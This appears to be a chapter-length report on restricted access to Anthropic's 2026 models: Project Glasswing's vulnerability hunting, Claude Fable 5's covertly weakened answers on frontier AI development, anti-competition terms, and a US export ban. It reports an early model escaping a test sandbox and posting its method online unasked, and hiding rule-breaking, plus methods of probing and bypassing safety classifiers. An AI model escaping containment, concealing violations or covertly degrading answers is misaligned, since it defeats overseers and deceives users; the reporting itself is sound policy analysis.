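The British and Montanan laws deal with models that people can already get. A company can also restrict a model without any law, by never offering it to the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead it let chosen organisations use the model to look for security flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

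Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to guard against a specific danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* points out that this was a general precaution, taken because OpenAI did not know what people might do with the model.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Earlier models could find vulnerabilities but were poor at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran on flaws in the Firefox web browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

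According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the figure of 181 does not represent that many different ways to attack a browser. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a hijacked page can do. Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models when the testers removed those two flaws.

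Anthropic's researchers searched for unknown vulnerabilities by putting a program and its source code on an isolated machine and giving the model a one-paragraph request to find one. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy threw out the trivial findings. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

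Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. If anyone could buy access, many more people could carry out serious attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for hacking. Anthropic therefore expected other companies' models to gain the same ability soon.

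No regulator ordered the restriction, and according to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it either. ABI Research, a market research firm, mentions another possible reason for it, that Anthropic was short of computing power, but outsiders can't tell how much this mattered.

### How Anthropic chose the partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security and networking firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them. The Pentagon was also a member, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind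 closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and let the maintainers of open-source software (often volunteers) apply for access. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because a defender may need to write an exploit to show that a flaw is real.

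On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of them worked in fields the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations that met its security requirements and where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. After the expansion, only about 200 organisations had access, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this good.

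### What people without access could learn

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it did not make generally available. Some of the findings were unflattering. In one test, researchers told an early version to break out of a secure computer and send a message to the person running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In rare cases, early versions also tried to hide that they had broken a rule.

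Anthropic withheld the model's weights and access to it from the public, but did not keep its abilities strictly secret. The public still learned of them late. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Outsiders first heard of the model about two weeks before the launch, when the company accidentally leaked a draft blog post, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

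Most of the published evidence came from Anthropic. The main independent check was by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. AISI found that a later version succeeded in six, and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

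These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually dangerous, but the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the launch and offered to help the government test the model, but Platformer could not establish whether the government had accepted.

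Outsiders had to trust Anthropic about most of the vulnerabilities. More than 99% of them were still unfixed at launch, and describing them would have helped attackers. For some reports, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short code computed from the report's text. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and check that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the finding is correct or important.

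Carlini and colleagues promised to release the reports behind their hashes within 135 days of telling the software's makers. In July, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) that Anthropic's public record of findings had not grown since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their deadline for publication. Anthropic updated the record around the start of September, but Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched findings while its detailed list showed only 202. The public record allowed an outsider to find these problems, but nobody outside Anthropic could make the company correct them.

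Anthropic also did not say at first how many of the model's findings were false alarms. It said only that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. In May it reported that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms it had engaged, had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities and 62.4% to be of high or critical severity.

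The software's maintainers rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity looked at the findings that both had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. He also cites Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five findings and concluded that only one was a vulnerability. Most of the flaws seem to be real, but counts of serious ones based on Claude's own ratings are probably too high.

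Partners knew much more than the public, but for the first weeks confidentiality agreements limited what they could tell others. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent danger. Anthropic said the partners had asked for the agreements, and relaxed them so that partners could share findings with other companies and the public. These agreements are the part of the programme closest to what critics of restricted AI fear, because they kept useful knowledge from people who needed to defend themselves.

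### A private company chooses whom to protect

Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out on the day of the launch that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. (A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's makers.) Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, added that thieves now had a much stronger motive to steal the model's weights.

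Piper described this power but did not accuse Anthropic of abusing it. Some of it is unavoidable, because anyone who looks for flaws to fix will know about them before others do. But a human security team might know of a few such flaws at a time, while Anthropic knew of thousands, and the public had no way to check what the company did with them.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie focus on Anthropic's choice of partners. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and that it was sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software. But they objected to one company deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, the people who suffered would have had no say in the choice.

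Schneier and Lie also gave a technical reason for involving more people. The model probably works best on code similar to its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. It may do worse on medical devices, factory controls or the software of a small regional bank. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for the model's weakness there, and fifty large companies may employ few people with the same knowledge. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for academic researchers and specialists, independent audits, and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

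The June expansion partly addressed this by adding suppliers to hospitals and utilities. But the 100-million-person criterion still favours big organisations, and a small bank's software would fall far short of it. Wider access also adds risk, because every new user might misuse the model or let somebody else in. Audits and published figures carry much less of that risk, so there is less reason to delay them. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

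Another complaint is that the restriction was mostly for publicity. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that many reporters repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He accepted that the new model was better at attacks, but he thought the problem extended to other models, because the security company Aisle had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, however. A reader commenting on his post also argued that Aisle had told these models where to look, which would be far easier than searching a whole program.

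### Did defenders get a useful head start?

Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. The danger is the period before defenders have caught up, and restricting the model was meant to let them repair the most important systems before attackers had anything similar. The independent programmer Simon Willison agreed, saying in the title of a launch-day post (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me", though nobody could know then how long the head start would last.

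Mythos Preview's lead was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general sale by 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, and Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found the two models comparable. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored about three percentage points higher than Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks and completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would match the leading closed ones at finding flaws in about six months. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

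If OpenAI's safeguards stopped attackers from using these abilities, the real head start was longer than 23 days. But Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

Software makers could not fix much in that time. The table shows Anthropic's figures for open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from a mailing-list message on the site of Openwall (2026), a security project. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

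| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Three weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale, maintainers had patched fewer than 100 of the reported flaws, as far as Anthropic knew. The true number may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Most of the delay came from the work people have to do to confirm that each flaw is real, report it and write a repair that does not break anything else. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

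Large companies, which can pay people to repair their own code, did better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, 21 major organisations, including several Glasswing partners, disclosed about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities in July, roughly five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. Some of the increase is probably due to more interest in looking for flaws, and the count does not measure how many of the repairs users had installed.

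Owners need to install patches promptly because a patch can also help attackers. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that an attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack machines that haven't been patched yet. A hospital that updates its computers twice a year may be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before.

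There was no great wave of attacks in the first half of 2026. Garrity traced 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help and could confirm attacks on only 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Only one of the 14 came from Glasswing. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that attackers who used AI mostly did so to improve their existing methods.

Garrity concludes that people had overhyped the danger, though he also thinks giving defenders better models helps them more than it helps attackers. A supporter of the restriction could reply that attacks stayed rare because defenders got the model first. The figures fit both accounts, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April. They also cover only a few months, and attackers often take longer than that to use a flaw.

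The head start therefore seems to have helped some of the chosen companies a good deal and open-source projects much less. So the choice of partners matters more than Anthropic implies in defending the restriction, because the organisations it chose first had the most time to use the model before others could buy something similar.

### One model, two versions

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit help with risky work in areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other version, which uses the same underlying model but is available only to organisations the company has vetted. This version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look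 for misuse.

In October Anthropic replaced its single list of Glasswing partners with a programme that has three access levels and lets any security team apply. Biologists apply through a separate programme. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, but in June the US government showed that it could overrule the company when it banned the export of two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The public can learn more about this model than it could about Mythos Preview, because anyone can question Fable 5.2 and see where it refuses. But users cannot tell from a refusal what the model could have done without its safeguards, and some of the limits in Fable 5 were hidden from them. Anthropic publishes Mythos 5.2's hacking scores, such as 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, but most people cannot check those scores. A technician who wants to examine the software in her hospital's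 drug pumps can now start with Fable 5.2, but if its safeguards stop her, she has to convince Anthropic that she is a defender.

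## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on help with building AI models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first of its Mythos-class models that anyone could buy. If users asked for help with building a leading AI model, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer than it could have, without telling them. A refusal would at least have shown them that there was a limit. Anthropic disclosed this hidden limit in the model's system card, and dropped the secrecy the next day after an outcry.

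### What the system card disclosed

Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. These relied on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Section 1.5 of the card also described a limit on "frontier LLM development", which means work on the most capable large language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, preserves the original wording. It gave three examples of the work Anthropic had in mind:

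- building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares data and feeds it to a model during the main stage of training;
- building distributed training infrastructure, which lets thousands of chips train one model together;
- designing machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations.

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The card named three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model processed it. It could also use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

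The card said that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic left all of this out of the launch announcement. It listed the subjects the classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 took over. The promise was accurate, because Opus did not take over when the hidden limit applied. But anyone who read only the announcement would have assumed that Anthropic always told users when it limited the model.

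### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would enforce that rule against the people most willing to break it.

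The safety reason only partly fits the policy. According to the card, the limit depended on what customers asked for, not how careful they were, so a developer with excellent safeguards would get the same weak answers as a reckless one. Anthropic's own researchers could still use the full model. Jeremy Howard had predicted in 2023 that the staff of leading companies would keep the strongest models and use them to build the next ones. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports his objection that Anthropic was now doing this while sabotaging others who tried. The policy makes sense as a safety measure only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

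It is also unclear how much the limit would have slowed anyone down. Anthropic judged in its card that Mythos 5 was still well below the company's own engineers at AI research. A model can save engineers time without replacing them, but Anthropic gave no estimate in Section 1.5 of how much time competitors would lose. OpenAI could use its own strong model, but universities and small developers had no such alternative, so the limit would probably have hurt them more.

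In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if its motives were partly commercial, to stop others from using its best models to develop frontier models, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake. The distinction is useful because a competitor can go elsewhere if a company openly refuses to help, but may waste months of work if the company only pretends to help.

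### The argument for hiding the limit

A visible block can help people get round it, because they can send many versions of a request, see which ones the classifier stops, and adjust. Britain's AI Security Institute had recently published an automated method for doing this. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, which is critical of the policy overall, suggests that hidden limits are harder to defeat because the attacker gets no clear signal. A slightly worse answer than usual could mean that the limit is still working or that the model has made a mistake.

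*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a similar explanation that Anthropic gave later, in which the secrecy was partly a way to release the model sooner. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so it has to make them robust, which takes time. It could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags).

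The essay points out that if hiding a limit works this well, it is odd that Anthropic did not also hide its limits on help with hacking and biological weapons. One commenter on the essay argued that a foreign government's experts would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, and only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted this, because those experts would never have seen the full-strength answers to compare them with. Experts could, however, run the code that Fable 5 wrote and compare it with code from other models. Anthropic dropped the policy before anyone could find out which commenter was right.

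### What users could not find out

Suppose a university researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for a new training method that she hopes will make models more honest. The code runs, but the results are poor. Her idea may be wrong, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake. Or a classifier may have wrongly flagged her project as frontier development, and the model gave her deliberately bad code. She can investigate the first two explanations but cannot rule out the third, and she may give up on a good idea.

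The 0.03% figure would not reassure a researcher, because she cannot tell whether it includes her requests. Much AI safety research involves training models or studying their internal workings, which is close to the work Anthropic wanted to limit. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their projects would trigger the limit and were very reluctant to use the model. The policy could therefore harm people even if it never limited their requests.

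Users also could not report any mistakes the hidden safeguard made. This matters because the visible classifiers made plenty. On 10 June a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the biology safeguard switched him to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time his article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Anthropic could also have widened the hidden safeguard's scope without outsiders noticing.

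The hidden limit also made it harder for outsiders to learn what the model could do. An academic testing how well Fable 5 could help build frontier models might have measured the weakened version and published a score that was too low. Anthropic and the testers it chose could still examine the full model. This is a clear case of capability secrecy, and governments have good reason to watch the ability it hid, because AI that speeds up AI research could make other dangers arrive sooner.

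Other critics worried more about power. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was quietly entrenching its market position. He said he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

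Some of the criticism went too far. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. The tasks listed in Section 1.5 have little to do with most medical research, though the visible biology safeguard could hinder that research.

### Terms of service that forbid competition

Anthropic was enforcing a kind of rule common among AI companies. The table shows examples from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*, the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), a survey by the computer scientist Henderson and the law professor Lemley.

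| Terms | What customers may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for consumers (October 2025) | Develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI models |
| Anthropic, for businesses | Build a competing product or train competing models, unless Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI, for EU users (May 2026) | Use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Google, Gemini API (February 2025) | Develop models that compete with the service |
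| Microsoft, Copilot (July 2024) | Use the service or its data to create, train or improve any other AI service |
| Meta, Llama 2 (July 2023) | Use the model or its outputs to improve other language models (Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3.1) |

It is often hard to tell what these rules cover. The consumer terms could be read to forbid a student from asking Claude to help train a spam filter, even though the student is not competing with Anthropic in any ordinary sense. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five leading AI companies and found that researchers often have to guess whether the company would allow a project, and that the terms can change while the project is under way.

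Companies have rarely enforced these rules formally. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of some suspended accounts, but of no AI developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms. Researchers at Stanford had openly used ChatGPT's answers to train a small model called Alpaca, and many others had done similar things. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who break the rules.

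Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce most of these clauses:

- AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' outputs, and perhaps none in the weights, so it is unclear what they are licensing.
- A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online, a competitor who finds them there has promised Anthropic nothing.
- Courts may refuse to enforce a promise not to compete because it is against public policy.

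A company can still usually refuse to serve someone. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, though it promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. Most disputes go to private arbitration, so the public would learn little about them.

Henderson and Lemley advised AI companies to rely more on technical measures and less on doubtful contracts. Anthropic's hidden limit was such a measure, and it shows a drawback of the advice. To win a lawsuit, Anthropic would have had to prove that a customer broke the rule and persuade a judge that the rule was lawful. Even a suspended customer knows about the suspension and can object. A customer under the hidden limit would have had no accusation to contest, and would presumably have kept paying for Fable 5, which cost twice as much as Opus.

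Competition law may not help such a customer either. Three months before the release, Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warned that AI companies might degrade their service to customers who were also rivals, and that US antitrust law was unlikely to prevent it. It suggested banning unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* compares the problem to internet providers slowing down competing phone and video services. Under the suggested ban, a regulator could ask Anthropic to show that a limit was really about safety. But a limit like this one would be hard to judge, because it served both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests.

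### The reversal

Late on 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. It apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. API users get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests, at least at first. One user said he was switched to Opus when he asked Fable 5 to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was still good, and he would not have known about the switch without the notice. The new policy was probably more restrictive for him than the old one, but he could see what had happened and complain about it.

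The restriction on helping competitors remained. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic also rewrote Section 1.5 and noted the change in a list of corrections dated 11 June. The new text explains the visible safeguard but drops the 0.03% estimate and the list of hidden methods, so anyone who wants to know exactly what the company first announced has to find a copy that someone else kept.

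### How well publicity worked

Public criticism changed Anthropic's policy in less than two days, while Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption rules lasted eight years and ended without a ruling on whether they were constitutional. The critics were in an unusually strong position because many were well-known AI researchers who understood the technical details and used Anthropic's products. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, which may have made it more concerned about its reputation.

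They also depended on Anthropic's own disclosure. The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and people noticed it because readers pointed it out. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* credits one of them, Jonathon Ready. If Anthropic had left the passage out, outsiders might never have discovered a limit that affected three requests in 10,000. Users can sometimes detect a broader change, as when developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's coding tool had become worse after the company quietly altered it. But a narrow limit on difficult research questions is much easier to mistake for the model's ordinary failures.

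This gives companies a bad incentive. Anthropic deserves criticism for leaving the limit out of its announcement, but it did publish the information its critics used against it. Another company might conclude that publishing nothing is safer.

Anthropic gave up the secrecy, which had angered almost everyone, but kept the restriction on competitors. Its critics could embarrass it but could not make it show that the restriction made the world safer. Users also have to trust that no hidden limits remain at Anthropic and that other AI companies have none. An independent auditor could check this by comparing the answers customers receive with those of the unrestricted model. The auditor could report whether a company was secretly weakening its answers and still withhold details that would help people get round its safeguards.

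## The June 2026 executive order and the export ban on two Anthropic models

Two days after Anthropic promised to stop hiding Fable 5's limits, the US government forced it to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards available only to chosen partners. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of such models and stated that it did not create a compulsory licensing system.

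### What the order set up

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, consults other officials and then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The test deals only with hacking, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model "covered".

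The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development was covered;
- let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners";
- help the government choose these partners, who would get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company gave the government a model on 1 March and the partners then had it to themselves for all of April, everyone else would wait until May.

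The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents the order as strengthening the country's defences without burdening companies. Officials are also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Schneier and Lie had objected that Anthropic alone decided whose software to protect first under Project Glasswing. The government would now help make that decision, but the order does not say how an organisation qualifies as a trusted partner.

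One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives companies limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section and another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could still use export law against a model. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

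Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft in May because he thought it too regulatory. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the only major difference was that the draft gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. The shorter period is a real concession to companies whose competitors release new models every few weeks. But the signed order kept the classified test, and a critic quoted in the same piece objects that most employees of AI companies lack security clearance and so cannot know how the system works.

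The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that had tested frontier models since the Biden administration. Axios reported that officials had told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while they prepared the order. After Trump signed it, they told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI expected to keep testing models for the government. If the report is right, this reduced what the public knew about models but not what officials knew, although nobody had restricted any model.

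### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on Friday 12 June, three days after it released the two models. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

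Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not reliably check its users' nationality, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later sued over the ban. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

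The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government negotiated in private for the next two weeks. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, was among the foreign users who had lost access.

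On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the ban. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place but that he could change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

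He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because the government had just disclaimed preclearance.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also stopped more harmless requests for help with ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four further commitments to the government, some of which extended work already under way:

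- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell them about serious ways round its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

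The agreement may include other terms. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. For releases, this could mean anything from telling officials a week ahead to waiting for their permission.

### Treating an online answer as an export

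Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets it notify a particular company that it must get a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect without a published rule.

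US export law has long applied to people inside the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague, the law can treat this as an export to Canada. This is why a letter about exports could stop Anthropic's own staff from using its models.

Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises technology companies, considered several parts of the letter unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

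Treating online access as an export was newer still. When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, she receives text, and the weights stay on the server. The abandoned 2025 rule had controlled only the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, as long as they did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department did not already have it.

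There is a sensible argument for controlling online access to a model as well as its weights, but it supports a new law better than it supports such a sudden change in how the old one is read. The old advice concerned programs that did a fixed job, and a foreign customer who used one online learned little about how to build it. A spy who wants to break into a power company does not need a model's weights if he can ask the model for help over the internet. The risk that worried Lutnick came from the models' answers, so a control on the weights alone would not have addressed it.

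The letter's reach is harder to defend, because Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, yet the licence requirement applied to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. On 18 June, members of Congress asked in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process in Section 4817. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

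### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its programmers included Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked the court to cancel the order.

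Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It called the harm "existential" because a company that falls behind its competitors during a ban cannot get the lost time back.

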